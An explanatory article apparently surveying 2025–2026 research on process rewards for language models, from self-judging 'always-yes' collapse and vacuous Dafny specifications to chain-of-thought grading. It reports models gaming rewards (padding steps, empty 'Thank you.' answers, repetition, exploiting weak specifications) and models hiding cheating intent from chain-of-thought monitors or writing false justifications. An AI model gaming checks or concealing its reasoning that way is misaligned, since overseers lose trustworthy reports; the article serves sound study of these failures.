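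Averaging several judgments reduces the effect of random errors. If the errors on $K$ questions are independent, the variance of the average is at most $1/(4K)$, compared with up to 1/4 for a single verdict. But partial credit also rewards incomplete responses, and averaging does not correct a judge that is consistently too lenient.

With a separate 20-billion-parameter judge, the model trained with checklists scored 84.2% on IFEval, a test of instruction following that a program can grade exactly, compared with 80.8% for the model trained with overall verdicts. With a 120-billion-parameter judge, overall verdicts did slightly better (85.6% against 85.0%). The smaller judge recognised 87.3% of the requirements that a response met, but only 47.7% of fully correct responses when asked for one verdict. Partial credit is probably important to the checklists' advantage with this judge. If the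 judge recognised each of six met requirements independently with a probability of 87.3%, it would approve all six only about 44% of the time.

Dash and colleagues then made the model its own judge, so it could raise its reward either by writing better responses or by answering "yes" more often when judging them. Its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. They call this always-yes collapse. It is a form of reward inflation, in which the measured reward rises while the responses get worse.

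They used four safeguards to prevent it:

- The model judges each requirement several times, and the program combines the votes.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known correct labels.
- It practises judging its own recent responses, labelled by its votes when these clearly agree.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on requirements with at least one "yes" vote, in responses that did not pass the whole checklist.

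| Training | Steps | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.9% |
| Own judge, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| Own judge, 3 votes, labelled examples, strong penalty | 100 | 74.8% |
| Same, with a weaker penalty | 100 | 75.6% |
| With its own recent responses added | 100 | 76.3% |
| With 8 votes instead of 3 | 100 | 77.0% |
| Separate 20-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 84.2% |
| Separate 120-billion-parameter judge | 500 | 85.0% |
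| Exact checks by a program | 500 | 88.9% |

The full set of safeguards raised the score by 3.1 points, or about 17 of the test's 541 instructions. These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show that the safeguards would prevent collapse over 400 steps. We also can't compare 77.0% directly with the results for separate judges after 500 steps. But separate judges had already brought the model to between 82% and 84% after 200 steps, so a large disadvantage relative to them seems likely.

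A further experiment shows that leniency is only part of the problem. When a frozen copy of the original model acted as the judge, it couldn't become more lenient, but the trained model still scored only 73.8% after 200 steps. The original model's judgments were apparently too poor for the trained model to learn anything from them. The full method adds outside information through labelled examples, so even this form of self-assessment needs an answer key for the judge.

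### Valid proofs of empty statements

Formal verification removes the need to trust a model's judgment of a proof. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a developer specifies what a program must do, and the verifier tries to prove that the program does it for every possible input. A successful proof is about as certain as a proof can be, but it covers only what the specification requires.

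A careless specification for the program that counts integers up to $n$ not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 might require only that the result be between 0 and $n$. A program that always returns 0 meets it, and the proof of this is valid but doesn't show that the program counts correctly. Lean has the same limitation, since it will accept a theorem whose conditions contradict each other, which is true but never applies.

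In the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) found that models learn to exploit such specifications. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Dafny programs, giving most of the reward for programs that the verifier accepted. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. But one specification required only a result of at least 0, and the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, and the model called it.

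Tan looked closely at responses to only five problems, so it's unclear how much of the 58.1% came from such shortcuts. A language model then rated all 2,334 tasks in a larger collection, and Tan kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful and difficult specifications. In a new run on these, the reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7%. The lower reward is consistent with shortcuts having contributed a lot to the first result, but the new tasks were also harder.

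Tan then trained a 30-billion-parameter model that could use the verifier's error messages to revise its program up to three times. This model improved from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan describes the improvement in the thesis as 9.7% to 31.1%, but the 9.7% comes from the smaller model with a single attempt.

Vacuous statements are an even greater risk when the model writes the specification. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for specifications such as `ensures true`, which any program satisfies, or `requires false`, which no input satisfies. Without this rule, a vacuous specification that passes could receive more reward than a meaningful one that the verifier can't yet prove. Banning particular phrases wouldn't catch "at least 0", however, because whether that is too weak depends on the task.

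*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by fixing the specification in advance. The Dafny verifier breaks a proof into separate obligations, such as showing that a loop ends, and the reward gives partial credit for the share that the model proves. A program also checks that the model hasn't altered the specification or made the verifier assume something the model was supposed to prove.

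| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Specification altered | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or lower |

As in DeepSeek's formula, an honest failure earns more than a false success. Here, though, a program can detect the listed forms of cheating with exact rules. The program also counts the obligations before the model starts, so the model can't improve its score by adding trivial ones.

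With this reward, a 35-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 93.5% at writing programs and proofs for held-out Dafny tasks. An otherwise identical run that rewarded only complete proofs reached 71.0%. The researchers chose the best checkpoint on the same held-out tasks, which probably inflates both trained scores a little but can hardly explain the 22.5-point gap between them. Partial credit mattered much less when the model received a correct program and only had to write the proof (76.7% with partial credit, 75.2% without).

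Even a good specification may describe only part of what developers need. In another experiment, the model had to fix a reported bug in a real Python project and prove that a separate, simplified program had the required behaviour. After training, its proofs succeeded for up to 88.1% of the bugs, but its fixes passed the project's own tests for at most 72.5%. The verifier checked only the simplified program, not the fix itself.

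## How step scores and counted behaviours are gamed

The Dafny verifier applies exact rules, but most process rewards come from a trained scorer, a language model acting as a judge, or a program that counts steps, phrases or tool calls. These are less reliable, and a model can often raise its scores without reasoning better.

### Adding up step scores

Suppose a process reward model scores the three steps of a solution 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, because the last step contains an error. Adding the scores, which is the usual way to combine them, gives 2.0. If the model inserts ten empty steps, such as restatements of the question, and each scores 0.9, the sum rises to 11.0 although the error is still there. The lowest score stays at 0.2.

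Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the two rules in reinforcement learning. Under the usual rule, with no discounting, the credit for step $t$ is the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest of these scores instead:

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps and $w$ is the worst step. Steps after the worst one get neither credit nor blame. In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by multiplying each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score, then adding up the results:

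$$r_i^* = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

With the paper's setting of $T = 0.1$, the example solution totals 0.201 without the empty steps and 0.208 with them, so padding gains almost nothing.

The researchers trained their scorer on the human step labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It was slightly better than the previous best at finding the first error in a solution. They then used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 mathematics problems.

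When step scores were summed, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write preparatory remarks without ever solving the problem. A nine-step response, with three steps of preparation and six of faulty solution, shows why. Summing gave the preparatory steps credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and gave every solution step a negative credit, even though the scorer had rated two of them highly. When the minimum score was used instead of the sum, all nine steps had negative credit, and the first mistake had the most negative credit.

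Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at training step 25, even with an outcome reward added on a tenth of the problems. Training on the minimum step score stayed stable for over 200 steps without any outcome reward, and reached an average accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on the outcome reward alone.

### Saying as little as possible

When a solution's score is its lowest step score, adding a step can lower the score but never raise it. If each step independently has a 90% chance of a high score, a ten-step solution has only about a 35% chance of scoring high on every step, compared with 90% for a one-step response. The safest response therefore makes very few claims that a scorer could mark as wrong.

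At training step 270, the model trained only on minimum scores started to game them by giving empty responses or writing "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday." Each step is scored from the text before it, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Cheng and colleagues saw this kind of failure in every run that relied on step scores alone. They detected it because they also logged whether the final answers were right, without using this in the reward. Correctness fell sharply while the process reward rose, and developers with no answer key would have seen only the rising reward.

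The fix that worked kept the minimum and added an outcome reward for a random tenth of the problems, about 800. This is probably enough because the model can't distinguish the problems that have an answer key from the rest, so a habit of writing "Thank you." lowers its reward on some problems.

The combination also raised average accuracy to 53.3%, but 4.5 of the 5 points gained over the outcome reward alone came from nine more correct answers on the 40-problem AMC23. The other two models gained 2.7 and 3.8 points, spread over more benchmarks.

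The choice of baseline can also accidentally reward responses with fewer steps. One version of PURE subtracted the average step score of the other responses once for every step. Suppose every response has a total score of 0.2 and the other responses have five steps each, so their average step score is 0.04. A one-step response then gets 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.16, while a ten-step response gets 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The model learned to put its entire solution into one step, which left no separate steps to score. The fix was to divide the baseline by a fixed maximum length instead of the number of steps.

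The outcome reward does not prevent all gaming either. In a run on another 7-billion-parameter model, with the step rewards doubled, some responses with right answers became long and repetitive at step 361. They passed the answer check, and the scorer's training data contained no such text. Training collapsed at step 365. Cheng and colleagues tried using a program to detect repeated text and withholding the outcome reward from repetitive right answers, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that the program missed.

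### Estimating where a solution first goes wrong

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, changed both the scorer and the formula. Their method is called conditional reward modeling (CRM). The scorer estimates $h_t$, the probability that the solution first goes wrong at step $t$, given that all earlier steps were right. The probability that the whole solution is right is then the product of the terms $1 - h_t$, and each step's reward is the logarithm of its term:

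$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t), \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1 - h_t)$$

Padding a solution with extra steps can't raise the sum of $\ln(1 - h_t)$, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. If the values of $1 - h_t$ for three steps are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the sum is −1.82. Adding ten more steps at 0.9 lowers it to −2.87.

This formula favours short answers for the same reason that the minimum does. Only the scorer can counter this. It learns from whether each training solution reached the right answer and where its first error occurred, so it should give a low probability to a response that stops before solving anything, if it has learned from its training data to recognise such responses.

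Zhang and colleagues justify the formula with Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem that adding certain rewards, called potential-based shaping, doesn't change which behaviour is best under the original reward. But when they train without answer checks, there is no original reward to add these to. The scorer's estimate is the entire objective, so its errors matter as much as any other scorer's.

Zhang and colleagues compared CRM with two other step rewards, summing each over the response. PRM classifies each step as right or wrong, while PQM learns to rank steps by how likely they are to lead to the right answer. Both rewards rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the responses became long and repetitive. They detected the repetition by measuring the share of two-word and three-word sequences in a response that repeat earlier ones. This share came close to 100%. In one example, the model miscalculates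 the sum of an arithmetic sequence, then repeats the same heading until only fragments of words are left.

The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged here over the six benchmarks that they used.

| Step reward | Without answer checks | With answer checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.7% |
| PRM | 36.9% | – |
| PQM | 36.6% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |

CRM without answer checks did better than training on answer checks alone, but about two thirds of the difference comes from six more correct answers on two 30-problem competitions.

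Further runs suggest that the sign of the scores partly determines how a model games them. When Zhang and colleagues took logarithms of the PRM and PQM scores, which makes them negative, the responses became very short instead of very long. However, a version of CRM without the logarithm also produced very short responses, although its scores are positive and should reward padding. Responses did not shrink under standard CRM, which keeps the logarithm, so the scorer's quality seems to matter as well as the formula.

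It is too early to call CRM immune to gaming, because PURE also looked stable for more than 200 training steps before its model began answering "Thank you" to game the reward.

### What a count of reflection phrases can establish

Zhang and colleagues counted expressions associated with checking, such as "wait", "recheck", "let's verify", "alternatively" and "however", per 1,000 tokens. During CRM training, the rate rose steadily along with accuracy on MATH-500. Under PRM and PQM, the rate hardly grew, and accuracy collapsed early. The researchers conclude that CRM encourages more meaningful reasoning.

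The count shows only that the phrases became more common. On the counting problem, a model could write "Wait, let's check: 1000 × 4/15 is 266.67, so the answer is 266," which contains two of the listed phrases but repeats the unjustified rounding. The word "however" may not introduce a check.

The comparison with PRM and PQM is also unreliable because the models trained with them filled their responses with repeated text, which lowers the rate of reflection phrases per token even if the model checks its work as often as before. This problem doesn't affect the rise under CRM, but many things change together during training, and a better model might use more of these phrases without being better because of them.

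Better evidence would be how often a check led the model to correct a wrong answer and how often it led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, as Ma and colleagues measured for S2R.

The phrase count's one strength is that the reward didn't depend on it. A bonus for each phrase would remove that strength, because the model could earn the bonus by writing the single word "wait" instead of checking a solution, which may take hundreds of words.

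### Judges that prefer a flawed answer

Scorers that rate whole answers can also favour the wrong features. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reward models on RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs. In each pair, one answer is sound and the other has a deliberate flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing step in the argument.

Two lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers for 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then inserted one flaw into each answer while keeping its length and structure, and law students reviewed the edited answers. The flawed answers were only 1% longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain much of the result. The other 419 pairs came from an existing set of general instructions.

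On average, the eight reward models preferred the sound answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models did not reliably do better, and results varied widely by type of flaw. When the flawed answer left out an appropriate caveat, such as a warning that a rule differs between states, the 3-billion-parameter model GRM-Llama-3.2 preferred the sound answer in only 21.4% of pairs. On one of the two tests of broken reasoning, six models chose the sound answer every time, but on the other, no model did so more than 78.6% of the time.

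These tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show that a model in training would find the same weaknesses. But a model can game the reward with just one feature that reliably raises the score. With GRM-Llama-3.2 as the judge, a model that dropped its caveats would usually gain reward, even though this judge chose the sound answer in 74.2% of all pairs.

Liu and colleagues' repair, HARVE, edits the judge without retraining it. A reward model of this kind turns an answer into a list of numbers $h$ and computes the score as a weighted sum, $w \cdot h$. For each of the three or four flaws that a reward model handled worst, they took the pairs that had fooled it and calculated the average difference between the flawed and sound answers' numbers. These differences define directions in which the judge can be fooled. HARVE then removes the part of the weights that lies along them:

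$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

where $P$ projects onto those directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. On held-out pairs with the targeted flaws, the average preference for the sound answer rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. Fine-tuning on similar pairs reached at most 69.6%. On the other flaws, the average hardly changed (79.9% before and 80.9% after), so the edit fixes the weaknesses that developers already know about.

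Editing the judge's weights may also create new biases. The edit multiplies the weights along each removed direction by $1 - \alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 would remove the feature's effect on the judge's score, but the values that worked best on development data ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. The edited judges therefore penalise features they used to reward, and at 2.5 the penalty is one and a half times as strong as the original reward. A model trained against such a judge might learn to add needless caveats.

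### Tool calls that disappear

Calls to external tools are as easy to count as phrases. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long videos. The model first sees an overview of up to 64 frames and can then call a tool to look more closely at several time windows at once.

After supervised training on examples of tool use, the model averaged 2.5 tool calls per rollout. The researchers then applied GRPO with rewards for accuracy and format, and the average fell almost to zero within seven steps. The overview was often enough to answer the question, so calling the tool brought no extra reward. Some calls also failed because the model wrote them in a different format from the one it had learned.

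Skipping the tool wasn't cheating, since the reward didn't require it. But the model also lost a habit that could have helped on harder questions. Yang and colleagues made several changes to restore it:

- They varied the number of overview frames between 4 and 64, so that on some questions a model could earn more by using the tool.
- They fixed the opening of each response and rewarded complete formatting, with a penalty for reasoning sections that the model left unclosed.
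- They added a reward for correctly formatted tool calls.

The table shows average tool calls during training and average accuracy over six tests.

| Training | Calls per rollout | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 2.50 | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 0.02 | 59.9% |
| GRPO with formatting changes | 0.19 | 60.1% |
| GRPO with varied frames | 1.36 | 59.4% |
| Full method | 0.21 | 60.9% |
| Full method without the tool-call reward | 0.04 | 59.7% |

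The number of tool calls predicts accuracy poorly. Varying only the frames kept far more tool calls than the full method but gave the lowest accuracy in the table. The full method was only 1 point more accurate than GRPO, and each result comes from a single training run, so there is only modest evidence that restoring tool use helped.

The reward for correctly formatted calls doesn't depend on whether a call finds anything. A model could earn it by looking at a random part of the video, much as Kimi's orchestrator could earn a bonus by starting useless sub-agents. The model didn't do this on a large scale during training, since it made only 0.21 calls per rollout. In the final tests, which used no random sampling, it called the tool on almost every question and usually looked at about three or four windows at once. On MMVU, a test of expert knowledge, it used the tool on every question, but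 its accuracy rose only from 68.0% before any of this training to 68.6%. Many of the calls may therefore have been unnecessary. Hiding the tool's results from the model and measuring how far accuracy fell would show whether they were.

### What makes a process reward easy to game

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to compressing many qualities into a single score. Some surface features still affect that score, and producing more of them is easier than reasoning better. Answers of very different quality can also get the same score.

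The failures of step scores and judges suggest that a model can easily game a process reward when the rewarded feature is easy to produce, the scorer rates that feature separately from its effect on the answer, and the scorer stays fixed while the model finds its weaknesses. PURE's "Thank you." responses met all three conditions. The table shows how far each repair removes them.

| Repair | Cheap to produce? | Scored apart from its effect? | Fixed scorer? |
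|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum instead of sum | Padding no longer pays, but short answers do | Yes | Yes |
| CRM | Padding no longer pays, but short answers could | Partly, since the scorer learns from final answers | Yes |
| Answer checks on a tenth of problems | Yes | Not on those problems | Yes |
| Filter for repeated text | Yes, if the filter misses it | Yes | Yes |
| Varied number of video frames | Yes | Less so, when the overview is not enough | Yes |
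| Reward for correctly formatted tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HARVE | Known flaws pay less | Yes | Edited once |

Blocking one trick tends to lead to another. Using the minimum stopped padding, but the model then gave empty answers. The filter caught some repetition, but the model then repeated itself in other ways. The answer checks in PURE worked better because they made part of the reward depend on solving the problem. A gate on the outcome reward applies the same principle more strictly.

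None of these repairs keeps retraining the scorer as the model changes. That would remove the third condition, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Zhang and colleagues' comparison included Prime, which updates its scorer throughout training using answer checks. Prime averaged 44.5% on the six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for answer checks alone and 46.7% for PURE with answer checks and a fixed scorer. These methods differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of updating the scorer.

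Wang and colleagues also warn that a scorer and a model that adapt to each other can come to share blind spots. Models that inflate their own grades are an extreme case. To avoid shared blind spots, an updated scorer needs information from outside the pair, such as known answers or new human labels. Known answers alone don't catch every failure, since the repetitive responses that preceded PURE's collapse at step 365 had passed the answer check.

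## Whether the rewarded reasoning produces the answer and stays useful for oversight

Step scores and counts of reflection phrases don't show whether the written reasoning affected the answer. A model might settle on 266 as soon as it reads the counting problem, then write three paragraphs of correct arithmetic that it never uses. Rewarding that text wouldn't improve the answer, and the text would mislead anyone who read it to learn how the model works.

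*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures of a model's reasoning. Causal importance is how much truncating the reasoning changes the model's answer. Sufficiency is whether a reader can recover the answer from the reasoning alone.

### Measuring causal importance and sufficiency

To measure causal importance, a program keeps only the first $k$ tokens of a chain of thought that has $T$ tokens, and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to its eventual answer, and $p_T$ the probability after the full reasoning. Causal importance is the average difference between the two over all cutting points:

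$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The difference is a Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. For two yes-or-no probabilities it is

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\tfrac{p+q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[H(p)+H(q)\big], \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

With these base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

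Suppose the model gives 266 a probability of 5% during the first 80% of its reasoning and 95% after that. The divergence between 5% and 95% is about 0.71, so causal importance is 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.57. If the model gave 266 a probability of 95% from the start, causal importance would be zero.

Causal importance depends on where the decisive step comes in the reasoning. If the same model then checked its answer by inclusion-exclusion, and this doubled the length of the reasoning, the decisive step would come 40% of the way through and causal importance would fall to about 0.29. A reward for causal importance therefore discourages a model from checking an answer it has already found.

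To measure sufficiency, a program deletes every exact copy of the answer from the reasoning $t$, which leaves $t'$. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then reads $t'$ and predicts the answer twice, once with the question $q$ and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\big]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the reader's prediction, and the score is 1 if the two predictions agree and 0 if they differ. Agreement means the question added nothing the reasoning lacked. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because a reader can often reach the answer even when some steps are missing.

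Neither measure depends on whether the reasoning is sound. An attempt that rounds 266.67 down without justification could score well on both, because its answer depends on the calculation and a reader can repeat that calculation.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't need

Yu and colleagues trained models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. They chose tasks that their main model, Qwen2.5-3B, could sometimes solve but had not mastered, including geometry, small sudokus and matrix manipulation. They trained with GRPO on 20,000 examples of each task, using only the outcome reward.

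Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, meaning that cutting the reasoning short hardly changed the answer. On one logic puzzle, a Llama model's reasoning had shrunk to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

To find out whether the reasoning was useful, they also trained models to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average 5 points less accurate than those that didn't. On tasks where at least one measure stayed high, reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points. The model apparently stopped relying on its reasoning mainly on tasks it could learn without reasoning.

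The result is less worrying for hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, training with the outcome reward alone raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Most experiments with process rewards use competition mathematics, where models probably need their reasoning. Model size may also matter, since sufficiency generally improved in the 7-billion-parameter model.

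### Rewarding the two measures

Yu and colleagues then added each measure to the outcome reward in separate runs:

$$r = r_{\text{out}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{out}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

The researchers estimated causal importance from ten cutting points to save computation. Rewarding either causal importance or sufficiency raised that measure and generally the other one too, while final accuracy stayed about the same. The best weight was 1 for both rewards. Three further runs with the causal-importance reward also matched the accuracy of ordinary training, though they learned more slowly at first. The researchers did not repeat the sufficiency runs because of the cost of calling GPT-4o-mini.

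With a weight of 1 on sufficiency, a wrong answer with readable reasoning earns as much as a right answer with unreadable reasoning.

A model could also earn either reward without reasoning better. It could raise causal importance by starting with filler and leaving the decisive step until the end. It could raise sufficiency by repeating the question in its reasoning, because the reader would then have the question both times. It could also write 266 as "one less than 267", which the program that deletes exact copies of 266 would miss.

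Yu and colleagues tested for one of these tricks by removing paraphrases of the question from the reasoning and measuring sufficiency again. It still rose during training. They also found more concrete steps and explicit calculations in the reasoning, but GPT-4o-mini made that judgment and also supplied the sufficiency reward. Testing whether a person could follow the reasoning would have been more independent.

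Supervised training improved both measures on eight tasks where they had been close to zero. The researchers first had the model imitate 512 explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, sufficiency was about 0.75, compared with less than 0.1 without the explanations, and accuracy was roughly twice as high. The explanations also taught the model how to solve the tasks, which the auxiliary rewards cannot do.

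Yu and colleagues adapted the idea of sufficiency from Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who in 2024 applied prover-verifier games, an existing method, to language models. In these games, one model writes solutions and another learns to judge them, partly by practising on wrong solutions written to fool it. This training made solutions easier to check but improved accuracy less than training for correct answers alone. Yu and colleagues found no such shortfall in accuracy, though their models were small and worked on much narrower tasks.

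### Checking claims inside the reasoning

A program can also compare individual claims in the reasoning with known facts. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this verifiable process supervision (VPS) in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They tested it on chess, where a model has to find the best move and a chess engine can check its analysis.

They first trained models on 10,000 artificial examples with a fixed format. For each of three candidate moves, the reasoning states what the move captures, how play might continue and how likely the player is to win. A program can find these claims by their position in the text and score each type from 0 to 1. The total reward is

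$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k} w_k r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$. The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, and they shift during training towards the claims that the model gets wrong most often:

$$w_k \propto e^{(1-\mu_k)/T}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is a running average of the model's score on that type of claim, and $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour difficult claims. A minimum weight ensures that easy claims still count. Favouring difficult claims prevents a model from earning most of the reward by stating which piece a move captures while guessing the chance of winning.

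The table compares VPS with GRPO on the outcome reward, both after the same supervised training. A response is consistent if the model chooses the move with the best chance of winning according to its own analysis.

| Model | Training | Best move found | Error in chance of winning | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Supervised only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
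| Qwen3-8B | VPS | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Supervised only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Outcome reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | VPS | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

Under the outcome reward, the Llama model contradicted its own analysis in more than two thirds of positions. Its average error was 0.732, while claiming a 50% chance of winning every time would give an error of at most 0.5. The Qwen model also began repeating candidate moves, and the number of different moves it considered fell from 2.20 to 1.65.

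Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern on GSM8K with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 76.0% with the outcome reward and 76.3% with VPS, but the share of correct arithmetic claims was 65.8% with the outcome reward and 90.5% with VPS. The final answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning in 62.1% of responses with the outcome reward and 88.9% with VPS. So with the outcome reward, at least 13.9% of all responses gave a correct answer that didn't match the reasoning before it.

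VPS improved the same claims that it rewards, so these gains mainly show that the training worked as intended. Three language models also rated the VPS reasoning higher on other qualities at equal accuracy (3.4 against 2.6 out of 5 for Qwen), but the comparison model had not learned the fixed format, which probably influenced the ratings.

A model can write true and consistent claims to justify a decision it has already made. For example, a chess model could choose its move first and then describe it as the one with the best chance of winning. The reward for accurate estimates makes this harder, because the model's estimate has to be close to the engine's. Measuring the causal importance of the reasoning in the VPS models would test more directly whether it produces the answer. On arithmetic problems, a model could also raise its share of correct claims by adding trivial ones such as 2 +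 0 = 2.

VPS needs a source of correct values for each claim, as does a related method that checks an agent's individual actions. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gets these values from programs that can already solve the task, but notes that open-ended tasks often have no such program.

### The case against grading the chain of thought

Yu, Kim and their colleagues hold that rewarding checkable reasoning makes models easier to supervise. Other researchers worry that any reward on the chain of thought teaches a model to write reasoning that looks acceptable.

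OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) summarises work by Baker and colleagues on models that cheated on programming tasks. The models' chains of thought often contained explicit plans to cheat, with phrases such as "Let's hack", and a second language model could catch the cheating by reading them. When the researchers penalised such thoughts during training, the models still cheated in most cases, but their chains of thought no longer showed the intent. OpenAI recommended against applying strong optimisation pressure to the chains of thought of its most capable models.

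A small example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model passes a programming test in 20% of honest attempts and every time it exploits a flaw in the test. Passing earns a reward of 1, and stating an intention to cheat subtracts 2. Honest attempts then earn 0.2 on average, cheating openly earns −1, and cheating silently earns 1. The penalty removes open cheating, but training still favours silent cheating over honesty. Fixing the flaw in the test would remove the incentive to cheat.

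One group used puzzles and chess positions, where the models had little to conceal. The other penalized admissions of cheating but did not reward clear or accurate reasoning. Neither experiment shows how a reward for sufficiency would affect a model that cheats.

The rewarded reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint in the question. The models often wrote false arguments for these answers without mentioning the hint. A clear false argument could earn a full score for sufficiency, since a reader who followed it would reach the same answer.

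Causal importance should do better here, because a model that takes its answer from a hint already favours that answer before the reasoning begins. Yu and colleagues note that other researchers have used a similar measure to detect reward hacking in mathematics and code. But a developer who rewards causal importance can no longer rely on it as an independent warning, because the model may learn to raise the score while still using the hint.

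### Private reasoning and submitted work

Part of the disagreement disappears if developers reward only the work a model submits, such as a plan or proof, and not its private chain of thought. The rewards differ in what they score and how much they depend on another model's evaluation.

| Reward | What it scores | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|
| *ReCode*'s reasoning score | Chain of thought | Trained scorer |
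| Sufficiency | Chain of thought | Language model |
| Causal importance | Chain of thought | The model's own probabilities |
| VPS | Chain of thought in a fixed format | Program |
| Self-assessment in *DeepSeekMath-V2* | Submitted proof and assessment | Trained verifier and meta-verifier |
| Partial credit for Dafny proofs | Submitted program and proof | Formal verifier |

Rewarding a chain of thought when a trained scorer or a language model rates it highly puts the most direct pressure on it to look good. Rewarding causal importance puts less pressure on the content of the reasoning because no grader reads it, but this reward can still change how the model arranges its reasoning.

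Rewarding only submitted work does not fully protect the chain of thought, however. In *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a model had to work out which objects would set off a detector and then give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" only in the submitted explanation, to see whether it also became rarer in the chain of thought. They concluded that optimising the final output can obfuscate the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* also treats this spillover as an established effect.

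Spillover can happen in two ways. First, GRPO normally gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a penalty for the explanation also makes the reasoning before it less likely. Second, the same network writes both the reasoning and the explanation, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. Applying the auxiliary reward only to the tokens of the submitted text would reduce the first effect but not the second.

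The harm probably depends on what the reward encourages. A penalty for mentioning problems could make a model less candid in its private reasoning, while a reward for reporting flaws in a proof could make it more candid. But if the verifier misses most flaws, the reward for reporting them also encourages the model to conceal them. Researchers could test this by training a proof generator with and without the self-assessment reward and comparing how often each version notes flaws in its private reasoning that it leaves out of its submitted assessment.

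### What AI companies do in practice

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. They recommend that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Taken literally, this would rule out most process rewards on private reasoning, including sufficiency and VPS, but still allow rewards for a submitted proof.

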